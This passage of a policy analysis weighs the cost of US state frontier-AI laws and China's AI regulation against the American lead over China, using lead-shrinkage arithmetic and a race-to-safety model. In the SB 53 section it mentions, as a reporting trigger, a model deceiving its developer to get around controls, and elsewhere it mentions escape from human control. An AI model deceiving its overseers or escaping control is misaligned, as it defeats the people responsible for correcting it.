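One percent of a $25 billion training run is $250 million, more than 170 times the top of that range. The people Alexander consulted must therefore have been thinking of much more than paperwork, presumably the attention of senior researchers and the delay while projects wait for them.

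No developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with SB 53, although the law has been in force for almost a year. The best available testimony comes from Anthropic, which endorsed the bill and praised it for letting developers decide how to implement their safety measures and for sparing smaller companies. Anthropic campaigns for rules of this kind, so its praise is weak evidence that the burden is light. But other companies have spent the year lobbying against state laws, and a documented delay caused by SB 53 would have been their strongest evidence.

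Supporters of the state laws have made the same complaint. The essay *Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, on the New York State Senate's website, dismisses compliance costs as trivial for trillion-dollar companies and says opponents "don't even bother to estimate" them. One opponent, the American Enterprise Institute, has estimated them, but its estimate does little to support the opponents' case.

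### When a rule makes developers wait

A rule that halts research shortens the US lead over China by one day for each day it lasts. By the formula above, a 30-day halt would shorten the lead as much as a 23% rise in the cost of training, so even a short halt would shorten it more than any plausible spending on tests and audits.

A 30-day hold on release lets research continue but postpones revenue. If a developer's revenue doubles every year and each release slips by 30 days, its revenue on any given date will be about 5.5% lower, because it will earn what it would otherwise have earned 30 days earlier. If it cuts its compute in proportion, the country loses another eight days of lead. For a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year, the shortfall is 17% and the loss is almost four weeks. These estimates are probably too high, because revenue also grows as customers find more uses for models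 already on sale, and investors pay for much of the compute. Customers also lose by waiting a month for a better model.

None of the three state laws contains a hold. If an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act stopped a developer's training for 90 days, it would set that developer back about as much as losing half its compute. It would set the country back less, because the American lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. If another American company is a month behind the one under the order, the national lead shrinks by about a month.

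### What the arithmetic leaves out

A disclosure law can delay a model's release if companies can't tell what the law requires, and this is a more serious objection than anything in the cost estimates. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and researchers and lawyers have to decide whether an odd episode qualifies. In Illinois they will have 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe that an incident occurred, and New York's deadline is also 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act's standard is even vaguer. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. With penalties of up to $1 million a day, a cautious company might hold back a model until its outside assessor was satisfied, even though the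 bill would not require it to.

Spending more money also won't quickly increase the number of people who can judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. An earlier draft of SB 53 included yearly audits but delayed their start so that a "nascent industry" of auditors could grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped the audits before passing the bill. Illinois will require auditors with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and many people with that expertise work for the companies under audit. If auditing firms hire them away, the developers' own safety teams will shrink.

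The costs of separate rules can also add up. Ten rules that each raise training costs by 1% would shorten the American lead by two weeks. Ten that each raise them by 10% would shorten it by four and a half months, more than half of a seven-month lead. Alexander considers this possibility, and his main reply is that decisions about selling chips to China matter far more.

The existing frontier laws don't add up in this way because they overlap so much. Levi and colleagues call them part of a patchwork, but their comparison shows the same compute and revenue thresholds in Illinois and California. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets all three states' usual deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice. Developers still have to file with several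 agencies and track small differences in wording. California's law offers some relief, because the state may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own.

Start-ups may find it harder to know whether a law covers them. SB 53 counts the operations used in a model's original training run together with those used in later changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The wording isn't clear on whether a start-up that retrains another company's open-weight model must count all the operations used to train the original. If it must, a small company could become a frontier developer without training a large model from scratch. Its duties would be light if its revenue were below $500 million, but it would need a lawyer to confirm that.

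Safety rules might also lengthen the lead, as Alexander argues, by making it harder for Chinese spies to steal unreleased models. SB 53 is a modest example because it requires large developers to describe and follow their own security practices but sets no minimum standard. The FRONTIER Act could do more to stop theft because it would let a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which cover security.

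### The burden on businesses that use AI

The largest published estimates of the cost of state AI laws have little to do with training frontier models. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. He reasoned that conflicting state rules delay new products, raise legal risks and discourage employers from adopting AI.

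About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper contracts. Wagener assumed that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption among federal contractors by 20%, which gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services. The other $561 billion would come from taxes on a larger economy. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and Wagener applied the usual federal tax share of 17.3% to that increase.

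Wagener credits preemption with everything that Penn Wharton forecasts AI will add to the economy, which makes sense only if AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years under state laws. Penn Wharton's own very preliminary estimate is that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same period, so by his account preemption would save the government more than AI itself. If preemption instead raised the economic gain by a fifth, an assumption in line with his own about contractors, the extra taxes would come to about $112 billion. His earlier estimate, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), was up to $269 billion. The total more than doubled in six months, even though he had lowered his figure for AI's effect on workers' productivity from 25% to 15%.

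Critics have a stronger case against Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions about people. Alexander feared that it would leave some markets to one big company with good lawyers. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cite a projection by the Common Sense Institute that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the law. The Chamber then modeled the same rules nationwide. If those rules reduced productivity by 1%, as the institute had projected for Colorado, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030.

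That loss of output is about 0.15% of the GDP forecast for 2030, and the estimate depends on a productivity loss that nobody has observed. Broadband Breakfast reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker replacement on May 14, 2026. The original law was not due to take effect until June 30, so no business ever had to comply with it.

Crenshaw and Richards also report a survey in which a third of small-business owners said they would scale down their use of AI under rules like those of Colorado and California. Owners can't be sure how they will respond to a law they haven't yet dealt with, but such rules could plausibly reduce AI use, since a coffee shop or a school has no compliance department. If the United States is competing with China to put AI to use, rules like Colorado's could do more harm than SB 53.

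### What happened after other rules

Economists have measured the effects of some older regulations, and the results are the best empirical support for the competition argument. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store between 2016 and 2019. After the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The paper's market model estimates that consumers would get about a third less value from apps in the long run. Nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so a fall in entry removes future successes as well as poor apps. The study relies heavily on timing because almost every app was available in Europe, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

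French labor law made a cleaner test possible because many duties begin when a company reaches 50 employees, which gives companies just below that size a reason not to grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found a sharp drop in the share of companies filing patents just under the threshold. These companies also responded less to growth in demand for their products. Using an economic model fitted to the data, they estimated that the rules lowered innovation across the French economy by 5% to 6%. The loss was in incremental inventions, and they found no similar loss in radical ones.

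Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the broader claim that regulation explains why Europe has so few technology giants. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she blames Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh treatment of bankruptcy and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before the GDPR applied, which supports her view. But her argument is about why two continents differ, so it doesn't refute the findings on apps and French companies, each of which comes from comparing businesses within one market.

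These findings apply better to Colorado's law than to SB 53. The GDPR imposed a cost on a great many small developers, many of whom earned almost nothing from their apps and left the market. The frontier laws cover a handful of companies that have already spent heavily on a model and won't abandon it over a yearly audit. The $500 million revenue threshold resembles the French one, but a developer with $490 million in sales would have little reason to turn customers away to avoid publishing a safety framework. The French result on radical inventions is also mildly reassuring about the frontier, though patents are a poor measure of AI progress because companies keep many of their methods secret.

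Competition among American developers may be the bigger concern. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology services, such as advertising and visitor statistics, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, websites cut their use of these services by 15% for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. The state frontier laws guard against a similar effect by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their costlier duties. The FRONTIER Act would start its audits at $50 million for companies that spend enough on AI, so it would reach young challengers that have raised a lot of money but sold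 little.

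## How China regulates AI, and what its progress under regulation shows

American rules on frontier models have so far placed little burden on developers, but even a small burden could matter if Chinese developers bore none. The third premise of the competition argument depends partly on China's rules not slowing it down. But since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the government before offering a general chatbot to the public, and no American law requires anything similar. In practice, China's rules have been less burdensome than their text suggests, and very little of the burden concerns catastrophic risks.

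### The rules from 2022 to 2026

China began with ambitious goals for AI, heavy investment and minimal rules, a period that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates from 2017 to early 2020. In April 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily dropped the news app Toutiao for circulating inappropriate content, and its owner, ByteDance, blamed the algorithm that chose the stories. Zhang (2024) recounts this episode in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* and argues that the government regulated AI early mainly because it feared losing control of public discussion.

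China's first binding AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media followed in January 2023 and used the same register.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. Seven central government ministries and agencies issued the final version in July as the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", which rules out content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. They must also use lawfully obtained training data, take steps against discrimination, and protect the information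 users enter. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can lose the right to offer the service, and older laws on data and cybersecurity carry their own penalties.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labeling as a main reason enforcement intensified this year. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC penalized Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance apps for making videos and images.

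The newest rules cover AI companions. The CAC published a draft on December 27, 2025, according to the legal publisher Chambers. It issued the final text with four other agencies on April 10, and the rules took effect on July 15, less than seven months after the draft. They apply to services that simulate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, and they treat emotional dependence as a risk in itself, according to a blog at the University of Cologne. Rules for humanoid robots may follow. On December 2, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would let users switch off a humanoid robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

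### What a company must do before a public release

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a laboratory can train and test a model internally without registering it. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which includes a general chatbot but not a tool that a factory uses to inspect parts.

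The measures don't explain how to do the assessment. Regulators explained it in a technical document in March 2024, according to the European standards project SESEC. They then covered it in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025.

Under the standard, the company starts by checking a sample from each source of training data before collecting anything, and skips the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection. Then it filters all the data using software classifiers, human checks, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week. It also needs records of where the data came from, such as licenses and contracts, and consent for personal information.

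Next the company writes at least 2,000 test questions intended to draw out bad answers. They must cover 31 risks. Eight of these fall under socialist values and range from subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include infringing copyright, invading privacy and giving unreliable answers in fields like medicine. The main checks are as follows:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Result needed |
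|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

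The last check stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The questions it must answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

A model could reach the 90% mark despite doing badly on questions about socialist values. In the smallest test the standard allows, the eight risks under that heading account for 400 of the 2,000 questions. A model could answer half of those badly and still score about 90% if it got everything else right. But regulators review the results and could object to a model that passed this way.

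The company then files its assessment with the regulator and waits for a response. After releasing the model, the company must monitor how people use it, update the test questions every month and repeat the assessment after any important change to the model.

The human checks in the table come to 5,600 items for a text model. At two minutes each, one person could finish them in about five weeks, a trivial expense for Alibaba. Filtering the data is more expensive, but the wait for the regulator may be the biggest burden.

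The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax and Huawei's cloud business are listed among the standard's drafters. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### The first companies through the process

Testing initially slowed the release of Chinese models. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for a decision, while others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial uses of AI. He doesn't say how many companies were in either group.

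The process sounds faster in Zhang's account. Eleven companies received approval on August 31, 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect, and more than 40 models and related applications had been approved by January 2024. Both accounts can be true, because companies were already waiting when the measures took effect. Baidu, one of the eleven, had presented its chatbot in March.

Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that January that Chinese organizations had introduced 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval. Many of the roughly 200 others needed no approval because they were for research or for business customers. The process also got easier. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office instead of getting a license.

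### Sheehan's argument

Sheehan argues that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules for four years, and that it largely caught up with the United States during that time. He concludes that a country can regulate AI and still compete in it. He does not claim that the rules helped China catch up, or that Washington should copy them.

In his view, policy matters much less than money, talented researchers and compute. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build large systems. Chan adds that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Sheehan also attributes the American recovery of the past year to resources, saying that American companies have more capital and chips and would have them under any plausible set of rules.

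Sheehan also thinks China's approach kept the burden of regulation down. Chinese officials call it "small, fast, flexible". They write a narrow rule for each problem, reuse what worked in the previous rule and leave the details to technical standards. Officials who barely understood the technology in 2022 have since spent years meeting with companies and reviewing tests, which he says has made enforcement quicker and more reasonable.

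His evidence counts strongly against the most alarmist version of the competition argument. In 2023 China introduced the kind of pre-release approval that Sam Altman has called "disastrous", and DeepSeek released R1 within 18 months.

By Epoch AI's measure, China's lag began growing when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before China had drafted its generative AI measures. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, nine months after the measures took effect, and then roughly halved. A critic of regulation could say that the rules held China back until companies and officials learned to work with them, but the rules can't be the original cause of the growing lag.

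### Why the Chinese case proves less than it seems to

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have progressed without rules. If the rules had widened Chinese developers' lag behind American developers from four months to seven, Sheehan's history would look the same as it does now. Comparing China with the United States also can't isolate the effect of one policy, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

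China's progress may also affect how strictly it regulates. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese policy has shifted between prioritizing control and growth depending on how advanced and prosperous Chinese leaders believe the country is. If Beijing tightens its rules when the industry is doing well and relaxes them when it is struggling, strict rules and rapid progress will tend to occur together even if the rules harm the industry. The 2023 measures fit this pattern. The economy was weak, and the final text dropped much of the April draft, including a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content and a requirement to guarantee that a model's output was true.

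The exemption for research weakens the comparison further. A Chinese company can keep improving its next model while regulators examine the last one, so the approval process reduces its revenue and user numbers but doesn't necessarily slow its progress in capability. The exemption is limited in practice, because a company that plans to release a model has to filter the training data from the start. China's experience is therefore a reasonable guide to what a hold on release would do in the United States, but not to what a law that stopped training would do.

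Zhang challenges Sheehan's description of the rules as burdensome. She argues that China's regulation is strategically lenient and gives its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to punish them. When she wrote in early 2024, nobody had used the new AI laws to hold a Chinese developer responsible for harm, while American companies faced lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. Chinese courts were also helping the industry. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an image a person had made with an AI program, which American courts have usually refused to do.

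The government also kept foreign competitors out. By February 2023 it had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Chinese start-ups had to pass a political test, but they didn't have to compete with OpenAI for Chinese customers. An American developer under a similar approval rule would not be protected from foreign competitors.

Enforcement has become stricter since Zhang wrote, as the labeling penalties show, but penalizing an unlabeled video has little effect on frontier research. The written rules are strict, but officials have applied them leniently to the most important companies. Sheehan and Zhang agree that regulators have been flexible, but Sheehan considers this good regulation, while Zhang worries that it lets risks build up until there is an accident.

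China was also catching up to the United States, and regulation may slow a country less in that position. Copying American models probably narrowed the gap by several months regardless of Beijing's rules, but a country that has to find new methods itself can't make up lost time this way.

There are also signs that regulation can hurt Chinese technology companies. Between 2020 and 2022, the government carried out a sweeping campaign against the country's largest internet companies, which lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Zhang says the campaign deterred investment and discouraged new companies from entering consumer technology. But the campaign was much harsher and less predictable than the AI rules, and share prices don't measure innovation, so it is weak evidence of how much an AI rule like the 2,000-question test hurts companies. Still, officials act as though the AI rules do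 some harm too. They weakened the 2023 draft, simplified registration, and in November 2026 promised transition periods to ease the burden of future rules.

China's record therefore shows that a country can approach the frontier while its developers need clearance to release their models, and that American developers aren't the only ones who face regulation. It can't show that the rules didn't hold Chinese developers back, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much they did. In the formula for the lead, *L* − *d* + *c*, the delay from China's own rules is part of *c*. That delay was probably above zero in 2023, when companies waited months for approval, and is probably small now.

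### Rules on severe risks

China's binding rules on catastrophic risks are weaker than the American ones, which is the best evidence for the first half of the third premise. The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, and none of them is an ability to help build a biological weapon, disable a power grid or escape human control. California's SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it cover risks of this kind, while the Chinese assessment mostly examines the content of a model's answers. But the American duties cost so little to comply with that Chinese developers gain little by avoiding them.

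Beijing paid more attention to these risks during 2026. In July it was developing a state-led safety benchmark for large models, though the concerns Chen (2026) describes in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are data leaks and false answers. In September the CAC published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says extends to open-source models and AI agents. The earlier versions were guidance rather than law.

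The government went further with exports. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed banning exports of certain AI tools for cyberattacks and requiring licenses to export the core technology of leading models. The license rule would cover a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The controls were still a draft in mid-November, but exporters already had to register transfers of the listed technologies, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains.

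The first of these thresholds is the same as California's. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached it, and that the largest used about a fifth as much compute. So SB 53 would probably not yet cover any released Chinese model, even one that people in California use. Chinese developers' models fall below the threshold because the developers lack chips.

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the planned AI export controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In ChinaTalk's view, another purpose is to protect Chinese intellectual property. But export controls don't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model inside China.

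The proposal seems to have changed what companies do before becoming law. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have all reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models. Alibaba also released its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. The companies had other reasons for caution. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. American companies have also restricted their best hacking models without a law requiring it.

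On November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the government was speeding up work on AI legislation and on safety standards for every stage of a model's life. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026). The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* links the plan to fears that AI could escape human control. The disclosure requirement would bring Chinese law closer to SB 53, but had not taken effect by the start of December.

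## Whether China would overtake a United States that slowed down

If the United States slowed down, its lead over China would be *L* − *d* + *c*, where *L* is the current lead, *d* is the time American developers lose, and *c* is the time Chinese developers lose. China's own rules now delay its developers only slightly, so they add little to *c*. An American slowdown could add much more if Chinese developers depend on American models, because they would then lose time whenever American developers did.

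ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from and would slow down too. People who make the competition argument usually assume instead that China would keep its speed. Each month of American delay would then shorten the lead by a month, and a seven-month lead would last seven months.

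Let *k* be the share of each month of American delay that Chinese developers also lose. Then *c* = *kd*, and the lead after a delay of *d* months is:

*L* − (1 − *k*)*d*

People commonly assume that *k* is zero. If it were one, the lead would never change. Nobody has measured *k*, but news from late 2026 suggests that it is above zero. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and a single anonymous source familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, however, says Kimi K3 improved because of design changes, not distillation.

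*k* probably also differs between the stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects anti-distillation measures to affect post-training first, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). The large pre-training runs depend more on chips. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in November by building on an older model, which suggests that Chinese developers would slow down without American models but wouldn't stop.

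### Limits on compute or automated research

A government could slow developers by restricting their compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects such limits to erase a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it, because a lead shrinks much more slowly than the compute that supports it.

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the Institute for Progress's estimates that a 16-to-1 compute ratio gives a 13-month lead and that copying closes 6.5 months of that gap. It assumes that a law cuts the compute American developers use while Chinese developers keep all of theirs.

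| American compute after the law | Ratio | Lead without copying | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is more plausible for large cuts, because a developer can copy from the leader only what it doesn't already have, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Even so, halving American compute would shrink the lead by between a quarter and a half, far more than any existing American law does.

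The table also assumes that American compute keeps growing from its lower base. Under a fixed ceiling, the lead without copying would shrink by another 3.25 months every time Chinese developers doubled their compute.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal speed limit on automated AI research to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. He wants a new model to wait 60 to 90 days before it may help build the next one. Anthropic already makes its new frontier models wait 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's rule exempts safety research.

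Suppose that a new model makes research 20% faster but has to wait 75 days. Researchers would work at the old speed in the meantime and end up about 12 days behind where they would have been. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would end up about five weeks behind. A developer that produces two such models a year would face this delay twice a year. The waiting period therefore causes short delays while AI helps researchers modestly and long ones once it does most of their work, which is the situation Amodei wants the limit for.

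### Longer holds before release

Alternatively, US developers could keep building models at full speed but hold them back longer for safety tests. ChinaTalk expects this delay to preserve the true gap between US and Chinese models, and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that American companies hold every model for an extra six months. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the lead starts at seven months for released models and nine months counting unreleased ones. The effect of the hold then depends on *k*:

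| Share of the delay that China also loses | Gap between released models | Gap counting unreleased American models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| Half | 4 months | 12 months |
| All | 7 months | 15 months |

If *k* were zero, the publicly visible American lead would almost vanish, but American companies would be as far ahead internally as before. The right-hand column is the relevant one for an army or intelligence agency that can use unreleased models, while a business in Brazil choosing between an American and a Chinese model cares only about released ones. ChinaTalk notes that the American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese developers.

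Delaying a model's release prevents distillation only while nobody in China can access the model. Chinese developers would still have other ways to follow quickly. Giving trusted partners early access also creates more places from which the model could leak.

### Assumptions that would reverse the result

If Chinese spies stole a model's parameters as soon as training ended, the gap would fall to zero in every row of the table above. A hold would make this worse, because China would have the model for months before American customers did. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another country can copy or steal it overnight, and cites RAND's finding that AI companies are not on course to secure themselves against a state. He argues for slowing down because the companies need time to improve their security, but this argument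 works only if they use the time to do so.

Distillation could also become less useful, either because American defenses work or because Chinese developers learn to do without it. Then *k* would fall, and each month of American delay would shrink the lead by closer to a full month. If American defenses worked, the lead would also start out larger, perhaps 13 months instead of 6.5. But an advocate of slowing down can't count both the larger lead from blocking distillation and the delay to China from late American models, because China wouldn't be held up waiting for models it could no longer copy.

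Changes in chip supply could lengthen or shorten the American lead. Remote access to foreign data centers provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips provide another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If Washington cut off both and China found no substitute, the American lead would grow by almost three months, according to the formula from the compute estimates. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The Business Times reports that Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

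Chinese companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and many of Nvidia's less advanced H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, and Chinese compute doubles while a law halves American compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall to 4 to 1.

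Self-accelerating research is the most serious of these dangers. Suppose the United States limits automated research, China doesn't, and Chinese models improve 1.5 times as fast as American ones as a result. A seven-month gap would then close in 14 months. Chinese developers would have to keep up that speed as they ran out of American advances to copy, but automated research might let them do so.

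Parrack argues that its advantage in compute would also protect the United States if it slowed down. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. So if China began to catch up, American developers could return to full speed and widen their lead. He also suggests that a steadier pace may not delay progress overall, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

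The argument is reasonable, but it depends on noticing in time that Chinese companies have accelerated, which they could do for months on models that no outsider has seen. Parrack also considers whether China could pool its compute while the United States can't. By his figures, four Chinese developers working together would have more compute than one leading American company.

### How large a lead would be enough

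In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, but not to halt training. He argues that extra time would be useful now because researchers can learn how AI goes wrong from current models, which are capable enough for this, unlike those of 2023. But if democracies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, he writes, those projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

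Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. But he also says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If a slowdown in the United States didn't also slow China, the United States couldn't slow down by as much as he would like without losing its lead. To do so, it would need a much larger lead or an agreement with China.

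If Chinese developers also lose time, his limit is too strict. The United States keeps some lead as long as the slowdown is shorter than *L*/(1 − *k*). With a seven-month lead and *k* at one half, that is 14 months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, particularly because pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it.

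Amodei's company, Anthropic, delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but the delay shortens the United States' lead by that much only if no other American company is close behind Anthropic, and Google has released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October.

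Qian doubts that any lead over China would satisfy the people who say the current one is too small. She calls their worry "but China" and argues that it has more to do with psychology than with capability. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, she says, people point to another Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data. "Get ahead first" therefore becomes a permanent reason not to slow down.

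Her answers on the individual advantages are mostly convincing. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so developers in both countries pre-train mostly on the same Western material. China's strength in applications is at least partly real, but slowing frontier models would not by itself make American factories or hospitals slower to use existing models.

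People who don't say how large a lead the United States would need could still work it out. To slow down by *d* months and finish with a margin of *m* months, it needs a lead of (1 − *k*)*d* + *m*, where *k* is the share of the slowdown that doesn't reduce its lead. A 12-month slowdown with a three-month margin therefore requires a lead of nine months if *k* is one half and 15 months if *k* is zero. A margin is sensible because estimates of the lead differ by several months. Anyone who thinks nine months is too short could then say whether they think *k* is below one half or want a larger margin, and others could check their reasons.

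A very large lead can also be dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, quotes a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt their work. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. This is speculation about Chinese leaders, but it is a reason to doubt that every extra month of lead makes Americans safer.

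### A model in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the connection between leads and safety mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

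A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has two options. It can let the leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which gives it almost *s* − Δ. It prefers to let the leader win if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses:

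*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.3 would make the leader perfectly safe.

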